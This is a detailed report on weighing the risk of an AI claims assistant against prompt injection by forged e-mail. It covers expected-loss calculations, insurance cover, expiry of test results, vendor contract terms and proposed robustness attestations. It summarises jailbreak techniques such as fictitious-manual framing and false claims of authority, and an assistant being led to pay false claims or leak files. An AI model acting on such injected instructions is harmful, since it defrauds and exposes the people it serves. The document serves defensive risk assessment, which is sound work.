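The limited version is better on both estimates. Even if all 50 attackers succeeded, they would cost the insurer $300,000, less than the $340,000 that remains of the saving. The success rate therefore hardly matters to this decision, although more than 50 people would soon try if attacks were that easy.

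The insurer would do better without the limit only if the success rate were below about 0.06% per try. A tester would need roughly 4,900 attempts without a success to show that the rate is that low, so the head of claims shouldn't expect to remove the limit soon.

### Testing more

If the insurer can't limit the files, it can test until the upper bound falls below the break-even rate, at which losses equal the saving. The assistant breaks even when each attacker succeeds with probability

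400,000 / (50 × 105,000) = 7.6%.

Over 20 tries, this corresponds to 1 − (1 − 0.076)^(1/20), or about 0.4% per try. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 760 independent attempts without a success. If the assistant hasn't changed, the 300 attempts already made count towards this, so another 460 would be enough.

The assistant could easily fail this test even if it should pass. If the true success rate of attacks were 0.2%, half the break-even rate, the chance of no success in 460 further attempts would be only about 40%. After one success, the tester would need about 1,200 attempts in total to bring the bound down to the same level. The insurer and the tester should agree on these numbers in advance, because a tester who can stop whenever the total looks favourable will tend to report too low a rate.

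A further test costs money only once, while the limit costs $60,000 every year. But the vendor could replace the model a month after the test and make the results obsolete, and the limit would still work. The limit is the better choice here unless its actual cost is several times the insurer's estimate.

### Which assumptions matter

The insurer can check its assumptions by changing one at a time. The table shows the unrestricted assistant's yearly loss at the 1% bound with one input halved, and on the average estimate with one input doubled.

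| Input changed | Half as large, at the 1% bound | Twice as large, on the average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | $478,000 | $654,000 |
| Tries per attacker | $502,000 | $616,000 |
| Money lost per success | $933,000 | $343,000 |
| Chance of a leak, or its cost | $501,000 | $639,000 |

The cautious answer is fairly stable, because no single change in the middle column brings the loss below $400,000. But doubling any input except the money lost per success would reverse the favourable answer.

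About 95% of the expected loss comes from leaks, so lowering the payment limit from $2,000 to $500 would barely reduce it, even though it's probably the first change that people worried about an assistant paying claims would think of. Limiting the number of tries would help much more. With five tries per attacker, the loss at the 1% bound would be about $257,000, and the insurer could adopt the model without limiting the files. But an attacker can keep writing from new addresses, so the insurer can't rely on this limit.

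### Where the inputs come from

The insurer's formula is a short version of Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). According to TechTarget's *Using the FAIR model to quantify cyber-risk*, Jack Jones, a former security chief, developed FAIR in 2005 to express cyber risk in money. FAIR splits risk into how often losses occur and how large they are, then splits the frequency into how often attackers act and how often they get through. Users commonly enter ranges, such as 10 to 150 attackers, and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from the ranges thousands of times to show how the losses vary. Wang, Neil and Fenton extend FAIR with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which new evidence about one factor changes the estimates of others.

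Critics doubt that anyone knows the inputs. Rohan Amin, then JP Morgan's chief information security officer, called estimates of a bank's loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess" in the Risk.net article *Modelling cyber risk*. Jones partly agrees. In *Precise cyber modelling 'a pipe dream', expert says*, he urged banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy, so a wide range that contains the true loss is better than an exact figure that misses it.

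Jones's advice is enough when every value in the range leads to the same decision. The insurer's range for the unrestricted assistant, $327,000 to $956,000, extends both below and above the $400,000 saving, so it doesn't settle the decision, and a simulation using the same guesses couldn't settle it either. For the limited assistant, the whole range supports adoption, so rough inputs are enough.

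Jones points out in *Attacking FAIR* that some vendors sell proprietary models instead of using FAIR. He created FAIR and so has an interest in it, but a buyer should at least be able to repeat the calculation with different inputs. If a vendor's software shows only a final dollar figure, nobody at the insurer can find out that leaks matter 20 times as much as payments.

The number of attackers is the hardest input to find. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 501 American IT and security leaders, 77% of whom said an AI agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorized content in the past year; 57% reported confirmed cases. IRONSCALES, which sells e-mail security, commissioned the survey and used a broad definition. The survey can't supply a yearly number because it counts a company with one incident the same as a company with 200, but it does make an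 estimate of zero hard to defend. The fraud team's own count of forged e-mails is a better starting point.

The number of attackers may rise. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, William Altman of the analytics firm CyberCube observes that the cost of paying a team used to limit which ransomware attacks were worth running. Cheap AI agents weaken that limit. The same could happen with forged claims, so the insurer should run the calculation with at least 100 attackers as well as with 50.

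Published loss figures vary too much to use directly. CSIS's examples of companies' losses and claims over AI falsehoods and copyright range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a misleading answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. For data breaches, Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) links to a report of a record average cost of $5 million. If a leak cost the insurer that much, the average estimate would rise from $327,000 to $794,000 and the answer would no longer be favourable. The insurer's lawyers can make a better estimate by counting the files one attack could expose and pricing the notices, legal claims and fines. Capping the number of files also makes this estimate easier.

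The insurer should count only the losses that the assistant adds, because claims handlers also fall for forged e-mails. If the same 50 attackers already cost the insurer $30,000 a year, it should subtract that amount from the assistant's expected loss before comparing the result with the saving.

### Pass marks and scoring sheets

Many companies avoid this arithmetic by setting a pass mark, such as an attack success rate below 1%. A pass mark is quick and treats every vendor alike, and a manager eager to adopt the model can't argue with it. According to CSIS, Munich Re uses one in its insurance for AI performance. The insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays out if the model does worse, which both sides can check.

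A pass mark doesn't reflect how much a failure would cost. The insurer had earlier considered accepting a product if attackers achieved fewer than one goal in 1,000, with ten tries at each. On the assumptions above, a product exactly at that mark would lose the insurer about $10,500 a year. Rejecting a slightly worse product would mean giving up a saving of $400,000 to avoid a loss only slightly larger than $10,500. The same mark would be absurdly strict for a tool that drafts job advertisements and could be far too lax for one that controls medical equipment. The insurer could sensibly derive its mark from the break-even rate instead, then use it for similar purchases.

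A scoring sheet takes more into account. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests a score with five factors:

- exposure, or how many people, documents and tools can reach the system
- how feasible an attack is
- the impact
- how mature the defences are
- how easily the company can observe what happens

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) cites DREAD, an older method that scores an attack from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Scoring sheets like this help people decide which of forty products to examine first and avoid overlooking relevant factors.

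They are much less useful for the final decision, because the scores only rank risks and don't measure their size. Suppose the insurer rates likelihood and damage from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. False payments get 4 × 2 and leaks get 2 × 4, so both score 8. But at the 1% bound, false payments would cost about $46,000 a year and leaks about $910,000. The lifecycle survey also doesn't specify how to combine its five factors, so two teams that agreed on every score could still rank the products differently.

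Scores for a company's own defences are particularly weak evidence, and a high score for "defence maturity" can't replace a test. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders, which the security company RSA sponsored. Of those extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organisation, 49% reported an incident involving an agent, compared with 17% of the least confident. Confidence probably didn't cause the harm, since the confident firms may have improved their defences after an incident or noticed more of their incidents.

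Expected loss is the only one of these methods that measures risk and benefit in the same unit, but it is easy to manipulate. If the head of claims lowered the assumed number of attackers from 50 to 20, the loss at the 1% bound would fall to about $382,000 and the unrestricted assistant would pass. The insurer can guard against this by having different departments supply the inputs, as in the table of assumptions, and write them down before anyone sees the test results.

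The insurer can reasonably use all three methods: a scoring sheet to choose which products need a closer look, fixed rules for unacceptable outcomes, and expected loss for the purchase decision.

### What insurance would pay

Insurance could greatly change the calculation. Suppose the insurer's own cyber policy, bought from another carrier, pays the part of any leak's cost above $250,000. The average successful attack would then cost the insurer $17,500. Before any extra premium, the yearly loss at the 1% bound would fall from $956,000 to about $159,000, and the unrestricted assistant would look affordable.

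That depends on whether the carrier pays. If the chance is only 50%, the expected loss rises to about $558,000, and the insurer should refuse again.

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies covered AI losses for years because nothing in them excluded AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 27001, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI includes any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, so it would include the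 claims assistant.

State regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses, CSIS reports, citing The Information. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. A carrier that files for an exclusion doesn't have to use it, and AIG said it had no plans to use its own. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusion wording, didn't know how many carriers had adopted it, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer therefore has to read its own policies to see whether they exclude AI losses.

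Crime and cyber policies probably matter more for this purchase than general liability. False payments are neither injuries nor property damage, so the insurer would more naturally claim for them under its crime policy, and for leaks under its cyber policy. Claims Journal found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, with exclusions under discussion only in some areas. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance company Armilla, said the harder cases are those with no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorized use of a login.

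A prompt injection by e-mail falls between these cases, because somebody attacks the insurer but the assistant uses its own valid login. Leung and colleagues give nearly the same example of unclear cover when they ask whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer system. The insurer should put such questions to its broker before buying the assistant.

| Loss | Policy to check | Wording that may decide the claim |
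|---|---|---|
| False payment | Crime | Must the fraudster deceive an employee, or is deceiving software enough? |
| Leaked files | Cyber | Does "unauthorized access" include an agent using its own login? |
| Harmful action with no attacker | Cyber | Does "user" include an AI agent? |
| Wrong advice to a customer | Professional liability | Is there an exclusion for any use of AI? |

The last exclusion can be very broad. W. R. Berkley, a large American carrier, wrote one for directors' liability, professional liability and similar policies that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer's unproven allegation that the assistant made the mistake could let the carrier refuse the claim.

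Carriers seem unsure how the policies fit together. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the carrier AXA XL named four kinds of AI loss, including data breaches and payment fraud with deepfakes. AXA XL said each would involve different policies but didn't say publicly which one would pay. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes CyberCube's grid of six kinds of AI event against 11 kinds of policy. CyberCube left all 66 squares blank, so each carrier has to mark whether its own policies cover the event, exclude it or are unclear. The insurer could fill in a small version with its broker, using the four losses above.

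Specialist policies offer clearer cover, but what they cover varies. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million, easily enough for this assistant. AXA XL's AI endorsement covers companies that develop or run their own models, so it wouldn't help a company that uses a vendor's. The start-up Testudo insures companies that use vendors' systems, including against liability for disclosing protected information. But its policy covers only claims by other people, so the insurer using the assistant would still bear the cost of its own false payments.

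Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the public positions they found, 52.7% favoured cover. They took these positions largely from carriers' public materials and warn that counting only confirmed policy wording would give a much lower figure. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the previous year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

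Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a study by AIUC, which estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in conventional policies not designed for them. AIUC sells the alternative, so it benefits if buyers believe this. Its prediction of disputes is still reasonable, because after a loss the insurer may blame the vendor, and the vendor may reply that the insurer gave the assistant too much access. The vendor's contract may also cap what it repays, often at 12 months' fees.

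Insurers have started to ask about AI before they offer cover. In Hinton's *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions* (2026), Jeremiah Sahlberg of the consultancy Tevora lists questions about usage guidelines, inventories and procedures for evaluating risk. Beazley asks structured questions about AI governance. The security vendor Adversa AI reports that QBE's guidance includes ongoing tests of defences against prompt injection. RSA's chief executive, Greg Nelson, thinks insurers should ask companies for evidence instead of self-assessments.

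The insurer could use its test results to answer these questions, but it shouldn't budget for a discount. When PortSwigger, a maker of security testing software, launched a product that runs attacks automatically, it said that insurance hadn't come up yet as far as it knew (Hinton, 2026, *AI Agents Now Run Pentests On Their Own*). It is safer to leave insurance out of the calculation until the carrier confirms in writing that it covers this use. The insurer's answers also have to be accurate, because a carrier may refuse a claim if the customer misdescribed its controls.

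### The decision record

The insurer can now put the decision on one page. Suppose it chooses the limited assistant.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Adopt version 4.2 with conditions |
| Claims | One attack can expose at most one claim's file. An attacker with 20 tries gets a forbidden payment less than one time in five. Someone notices within one working day. |
| Evidence | Engineers tried to open other files through the assistant's account and couldn't. The tester made 300 attacks on this configuration and none succeeded. |
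| Gaps | The tester's attacks didn't adapt to the assistant's replies, and some may have shared an idea. The number of attackers is an estimate. Nobody has tested how quickly staff notice a false payment. The carrier hasn't confirmed cover. |
| Conditions | The database enforces the one-file limit and blocks files with protected addresses. The accounts team checks payments every day. The tester triggers a false payment without warning before launch, and staff notice it within a day. |
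| Residual risk | About $54,600 a year at the 1% bound, on the attached assumptions |
| Owner | The head of claims, by name, with her signature |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or permissions change |

The claim about payments is the strongest one the test supports, even if it looks alarming, because the 1% bound allows attackers to succeed 18.2% of the time. A vaguer claim would hide this from the head of claims, who has to accept the risk. If she finds that rate intolerable, she can ask, before she signs, for a payment rule that the model can't override.

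The assumptions belong on an attached sheet, each with the name of whoever supplied it. A reviewer can then judge the decision later without relying on how it turned out. At the 1% bound, the insurer expects about nine successful attacks a year, so nine false claims in the first year wouldn't show that adoption was a mistake. Thirty would suggest that an input was badly wrong, and the reviewer could ask the people named on the sheet.

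## When a result expires and what the contract should say

The insurer has set a review date of 1 June 2027, but the test behind its decision could be out of date within weeks, because the tester attacked version 4.2 of the claims assistant and the vendor may release version 4.3 in January. A buyer of AI products can learn from how makers of encryption software handle this problem, which they have struggled with for years.

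### Certified or patched

FIPS 140 is the American and Canadian governments' standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Accredited laboratories test each module. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which the two governments run together, reviews the results and issues a certificate for the exact version tested. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a full certificate lasts five years.

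When a maker fixes a serious flaw in a certified cryptographic module, the flawed version keeps its certificate and the fixed version has none, as NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains. A US agency then has to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one that officially counts as no protection. This happens often enough to matter. FedRAMP's *Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems* (2024) points out that some of the most notorious flaws, such as Heartbleed, were in cryptographic software.

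NIST strongly recommends installing the fix first and having a laboratory test it afterwards. It offers a faster review for such fixes because the ordinary one is slow. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, estimates that a typical validation at the lowest security level takes about a year, including two to four months of testing. He counted 236 modules in the process in September 2025. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 on 30 November 2026, including a storage drive that had been awaiting review since August 2025. A laboratory or maker can also cause such delays.

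Common Criteria certificates cover exact versions too. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) used software to match certified products with a public vulnerability database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates (5%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (7%). The true shares are probably higher, because the matching was cautious and smart card makers seldom report flaws to that database. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date, too late for the evaluators to consider them.

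A buyer can't assume that somebody will withdraw the certificate when this happens. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had ended within a year, and only two of them were for products with a known vulnerability. They also read 25 official updates to certified products with known flaws. One update fixed three flaws that had been public since before the product was certified three years earlier. In another, the maker left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off.

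Flaws in components are harder still to trace. *Chain of trust* (2024) identified 268 certified products whose certificates were archived while other active products still relied on them, in some cases for well over a year afterwards. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in Infineon's software for generating encryption keys. A memo sent to all EU members in June named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's identity cards used a different chip with the same software, and its government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before an election with electronic voting. A company that buys an AI product without knowing which model, filters and other components it contains could end up in the same position.

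### The months after a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report covers a period that has already ended, so it may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. If the vendor's report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and the insurer reads it in December, no auditor has checked the last five months, and the vendor may have moved from version 4.1 to 4.2 during that time.

Vendors usually cover the gap with a bridge letter, which states that their controls haven't changed materially since the period ended. The vendor's management signs it and the auditor does no new work, so the buyer has only the vendor's word. Buyers commonly accept one for about three months. The letter is still worth having because signing it may prompt the vendor to check whether it is true. The insurer can make the letter more useful by asking the vendor to list every change to the model, tools and data access.

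### How certification schemes are adapting

FedRAMP (2025) lets providers either install only certified updates to a cryptographic module or follow the "update stream", which contains the latest fixes whether or not they are certified. It now generally prefers the update stream when the certified version has a known flaw. In return, providers must report which versions they run and submit major updates for validation within six months of release. FedRAMP allows exceptions, since a certified module may still be the lower risk if something else already blocks the known attack.

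FedRAMP has carried this approach into its newer rules. Its 20x route to authorization relies more on automated evidence and less on written documents. According to *Using Cryptographic Modules*, companies in the first 20x pilot had a year to comply fully with the encryption rules, provided they showed progress every quarter. *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), part of the consolidated rules that took effect in June, allows update streams of certified modules. In October FedRAMP clarified that this doesn't cover new algorithms added by an update, because nobody has validated them. The insurer could likewise accept urgent fixes to functions it has tested but require a new test for any new tool.

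The European Union's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, has operated since February 2025 and lets a maker have its patching procedure certified along with the product. If a critical flaw then appears, the maker can release the patch while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product. This is sensible, but it works only for makers that planned for patches before certification.

NIST is trying to shorten the wait. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe software that checks a laboratory's evidence for gaps before a person reviews it. NIST is putting this into use during 2026. The project covers only modules submitted for the first time and leaves fixes for published vulnerabilities, where delay does the most harm, to a later phase.

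### Why results about models age

AI products change faster than encryption modules. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Like Kalkar and colleagues, they want each finding tied to stated conditions, but they also want it to lapse automatically when a condition fails. Some of these researchers work for organisations that audit or certify AI, including AIUC, and would benefit from more frequent audits. But the recommendation takes little effort to follow. The insurer's tester could write that its result holds only while version 4.2 keeps the same model, instructions and tools.

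A result can expire because the system has changed or because attackers have learned something new. FAR.AI's tests of two Grok models show how results can shift when the system changes. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. When an expert chose the attacks, the number of universal jailbreaks fell from ten to zero in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the other four areas of harm. Random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in the newer model.

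So Grok 4.5 would be an improvement for a buyer worried about biology, but not for one worried about cyberattacks. The two tests differed slightly because Grok 4.5 could write longer answers, but the shorter limit cut off fewer than one answer in 1,000. The comparison is good evidence that a newer version can be stronger in one area and no better, or worse, in another. By November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released successors to their flagship models in the same study.

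Attacks also improve, so an unchanged model that resisted every attack in July could fail against a method published next month. The July tests by Timm and colleagues didn't include the adaptive attacks published in 2026, but the team plans to revise its tests as attackers develop new tools.

Old results can also make a model look less safe than it now is. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, even as attacks became more sophisticated. A buyer who rejected a vendor last spring because of a poor result should ask for a new result before rejecting that vendor again.

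If the model does worse on a later test than on the first, the insurer can find out why by running both sets of attacks on both versions of the model. If the old attacks now work on the new version but still fail on the old one, the vendor has probably weakened something. If only the new attacks work, and they work on both versions, the attackers have improved and going back to the old version won't help. The insurer can make this comparison only if the old version is still available, which is one reason to ask for fixed versions in the contract.

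### Changes that nobody announces

A product can also change while its name and version stay the same. Anthropic did this openly when it restored Claude Fable 5 with a new filter on 1 July 2026. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, so its clean result doesn't apply to the Fable 5 that customers used in June. A vendor can rewrite an assistant's instructions in an afternoon without considering it a new version.

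The insurer can look for such changes by sending the same 200 suspicious e-mails to a test copy each week. Suppose the assistant normally passes 180 of them to a person. If the results vary independently, the number will fall between 172 and 188 in about 95% of weeks. A result outside that range will therefore occur by chance two or three times a year, and the insurer can repeat the test when it does. If the number falls to 160, the insurer should call the vendor and ask what changed.

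The test copy has to receive the same updates as the live assistant, or the check won't show how the live assistant now behaves. The insurer should compare what the assistant does, not its exact wording, because a language model may phrase the same answer differently each time. The check will miss a change that affects only attacks unlike those 200 e-mails.

### When to test again

Under the CMVP, the amount of retesting depends on the type of change. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), a change that doesn't affect security requires none of the standard repeat tests, but the laboratory has to confirm that security is unaffected. A fix for a published vulnerability requires part of the standard set. A larger change requires the whole set, and a module has to restart validation if more than 30% of the items in any one security category have changed.

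The grading is worth copying without the 30% rule. The model may be only one of twenty components in the claims assistant, so replacing it would count as a 5% change even though every answer could be different. The insurer should decide by the kind of change rather than the percentage.

| Change | What to do first | When to repeat the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance or speed | Read the vendor's list of changes | Not needed if the list is complete |
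| Instructions | Small regression test | If they affect payments or disclosure |
| Filter | Small regression test, with some ordinary e-mails to see whether it blocks them | If any attack succeeds |
| Model or reasoning setting | Small regression test | Always |
| Tools or permissions | Engineers check every limit | Always, for the harm the change makes possible |
| Data the assistant can read | Engineers check the one-file limit | If outsiders can write to the new source or it holds private data |
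| A new class of attack becomes public | A skilled tester tries it for a few days | If it succeeds |
| No known change by the review date | Small regression test with current attacks | If the last full test is over a year old |

A regression test repeats earlier checks to see whether a change has broken something. It can establish whether a particular fault is still fixed and whether ordinary software still enforces a rule. For example, if an engineer tries to open another customer's file through the assistant's account and the database blocks it, a few attempts are enough, because the database applies the same rule each time.

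A small test is much weaker evidence about how often attacks succeed. Suppose the insurer sends 60 independent attacks after an update. If the update has raised the success rate to 5% per try, at least one attack will succeed with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or 95%. If the rate has risen to only 1%, the probability is 45%, so the test would miss the change more than half the time. The insurer can't add the 300 attempts from the original test to these 60, because they were attacks on a different version.

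For the insurer, 60 attacks may still be enough to keep the assistant running until the full test. The database limits each attack to one claim's file, so the average successful attack costs $6,000. Even if each try had a 5% chance of success, 50 attackers with 20 tries each would cost about $192,000 a year, which is less than the remaining saving of $340,000. Without the file limit, the same attackers would cost about $3.4 million. The insurer should check the file limit after every update, including those the vendor describes as trivial.

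One success among the 60 is a good enough reason to bring the full test forward, with a person approving payments until the result is in. It doesn't prove that the update made the assistant worse, because a steady success rate of 0.5%, which is consistent with the original test, would produce this result about a quarter of the time.

Some of the 60 attacks should be old ideas in new wording. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because developers block the ones that circulate widely, but the underlying idea often works again in a new form. If the insurer replays only old messages, a clean result may show only that the vendor has blocked those messages. The quarterly AIUC-1 tests could supply fresher attacks if the vendor shares the results.

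If an update contains an urgent security fix, the insurer should follow NIST's advice on encryption and install the update before testing it. For any other update, the insurer can stay on the old version until the regression test is complete.

### Turning the schedule into contract terms

The insurer can follow this schedule only if the vendor tells it about changes and lets it test them, so the contract should require both. Large model developers and cloud companies mostly offer standard terms, and a customer of ordinary size can negotiate few of them. A specialist vendor of claims software has more reason to agree. The last column below describes common practice, which varies with the provider and the value of the contract.

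| Term | What the insurer should ask for | What large providers usually accept |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The same model, settings and instructions until an agreed date | Dated model versions, with no promise to freeze filters |
| Notice of changes | 30 days, with a description of each change | Notice before they retire a model; seldom notice of a new filter |
| Full reports | Scope, counts, failures and open problems | Audit reports under a confidentiality agreement; seldom records of attacks |
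| Permission to test | Attacks on a test copy, by the insurer or its tester | Tests of the customer's own set-up, within published rules |
| Incident notice | Two working days, including attacks on other customers that could work here | Notice of breaches of the customer's data; rarely of other successful attacks |
| Right to suspend | Immediate, with no fees while a serious fault remains | The customer may stop using the service; refunds are harder to get |

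The vendor can't promise more than it gets from the model's developer. If the developer gives 60 days' notice before withdrawing a model, the vendor can't honestly offer the insurer 90 days' notice. The insurer should ask to see the developer's terms before negotiating, since they show which promises the vendor could keep.

Fixed versions and quick fixes also conflict. A clause that forbids all changes would put the insurer in the position of the agency with the certified but flawed module. The contract could say:

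> The vendor will give 30 days' written notice before changing the assistant's model, settings, instructions, filters, tools or data access. The vendor may install an urgent security fix without notice if it describes the change to the customer within one working day. Such a fix must not add a tool or widen the assistant's access.

The last sentence closes an obvious loophole, because a vendor could otherwise deliver a new payment feature together with a security fix.

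The contract needs a separate clause on access to full reports because buyers rarely receive them. FAR.AI offers its unredacted study to governments, safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to a company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. The clause should therefore entitle the insurer to everything except the wording of attacks that still work.

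The contract should also say exactly what the vendor means by "tested". FedRAMP forbids providers from using ambiguous phrases such as "FIPS compliant" because a reader could mistake them for a claim that the module is certified. "Red-teamed to industry standards" is just as vague. The vendor should name the version tested, the tester, the date and the release of any standard it cites.

Testing usually requires permission from more than one company. Developers' usage rules often forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and an automated monitor can't distinguish the insurer's tester from a criminal. If the developer's rules require consent, the vendor should get it in writing. Otherwise, the developer could close the vendor's account because of the test, which would take the assistant offline. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial companies to secure access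 and audit rights from technology suppliers that support critical functions. Large cloud companies therefore have standard addenda for these customers, and an insurer outside the EU can ask for similar terms.

The definition of "incident" matters more than the deadline for reporting one. If it means a confirmed breach of the insurer's data, and a forged e-mail makes the same assistant pay out at another company, the vendor doesn't have to report it. The clause should cover any successful attack on a function that the insurer uses. The notice should also name the affected component and version, which Estonia didn't learn from the June 2017 memo.

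A right to suspend is useful only if the insurer can exercise it quickly. The insurer should control the login that the assistant uses to make payments, so that its staff can disable it at night without calling the vendor. The insurer also needs enough people to handle claims by hand for a few weeks. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, customers could have gotten at most a refund under a contract.

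The insurer probably won't get all six terms. It should hold out for notice of changes, because without it the insurer won't know when to retest and the other rights will be hard to use. If the vendor refuses, the insurer can run its weekly check, have a claims handler approve each payment, and sign for three months instead of three years.

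## What a standard robustness attestation should contain

The insurer has had to ask for nearly every useful fact, such as which version the tester attacked, with which tools and how many times. The vendor's other customers would have to ask the same questions. A standard attestation would list these facts once for all customers, in the same order for every product, so a buyer could compare two vendors without first working out what each tester had done. No such form is in general use, but researchers have published two detailed proposals that could serve as a basis for one.

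### A minimum that a model can fail

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with its jailbreak tests. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered jailbreak of certain common types should reliably get a model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues define these types through 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as asking the model to fill the gaps in a fictitious manual. The rest are 21 additions (such as a false claim of authority), 17 ways to disguise the content, and six follow-up messages.

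Passing the standard does not certify that a model is safe, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge, because the standard leaves out some jailbreaks, many harms and every failure other than misuse. Failing is informative because several developers already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks, and the failing model's developer could have copied them.

A model is also unlikely to fail by accident. An attack counts only if it achieves at least 54 of the 72 goals in an area of harm. In chemistry, where the judge did worst, it marked 7.6% of failed attacks as successful. At that rate, a useless attack would be scored as achieving only five or six goals. A model would wrongly fail only if an attack repeatedly caused the judge to mistake failures for successes.

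The same threshold lets some weak models pass. An attack that achieved 53 of the 72 goals wouldn't count, although it would be very useful to a criminal. A tester who applies such a minimum should therefore also report the highest success rate of any attack.

The automated part of the test seems to identify where a model is weak. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random attacks worked best in almost the same areas as the expert's attacks, with a correlation of 0.93. This is encouraging for an inexpensive test, but both models did badly, and the standard doesn't yet include the adaptive attacks that matter most against strong models.

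### Assurance that depends on access

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to grade the audit rather than the product. In their scheme, the reader's confidence depends mainly on how much the auditors could examine and for how long.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the system from outside, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
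| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, any decision, all relevant staff | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The hardware as well, with unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

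In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. That second check would help the insurer, which can rely only on the vendor's statement about which model runs inside version 4.2.

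Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high assurance level doesn't mean a product is safe. Buyers already mistake Common Criteria levels for grades of security and would probably misread these levels too. Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for companies that develop leading models, and the levels don't directly address companies that deploy other companies' models. The principle still applies to the claims assistant, because if the attestation states what the assessor could see, the insurer knows which kinds of mistake or deception remain possible.

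### A grade that readers can take apart

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing but doesn't specify which tests. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built a public system around the four risks in the Act's Code of Practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, presenting each item in its original form, in altered forms that kept the harmful request, and inside an invented workplace scenario. A dashboard shows grades from F- to A+, and readers can trace each grade to its benchmarks.

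Readers can also use a model's worst score on each item instead of its average, which lowers the totals by 14 to 37 points. Part of that drop would occur even if the wording made no difference, because the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average. In a blind check, 83% of the altered items still tested the original harm, so some of the worst scores may come from items that test something else. But an attacker can choose the wording, so the worst score is closer to what a buyer needs to know.

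A second control changes how much a model's capability counts against it. If s is the safety score, c the capability score and w the weight on capability, the result is

s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets a grade of 80 when w is zero and about 57 when w is one half. Lowering the grade for capability is defensible for public policy, because a capable model can do more harm, but the grade falls without any change in the model's behaviour.

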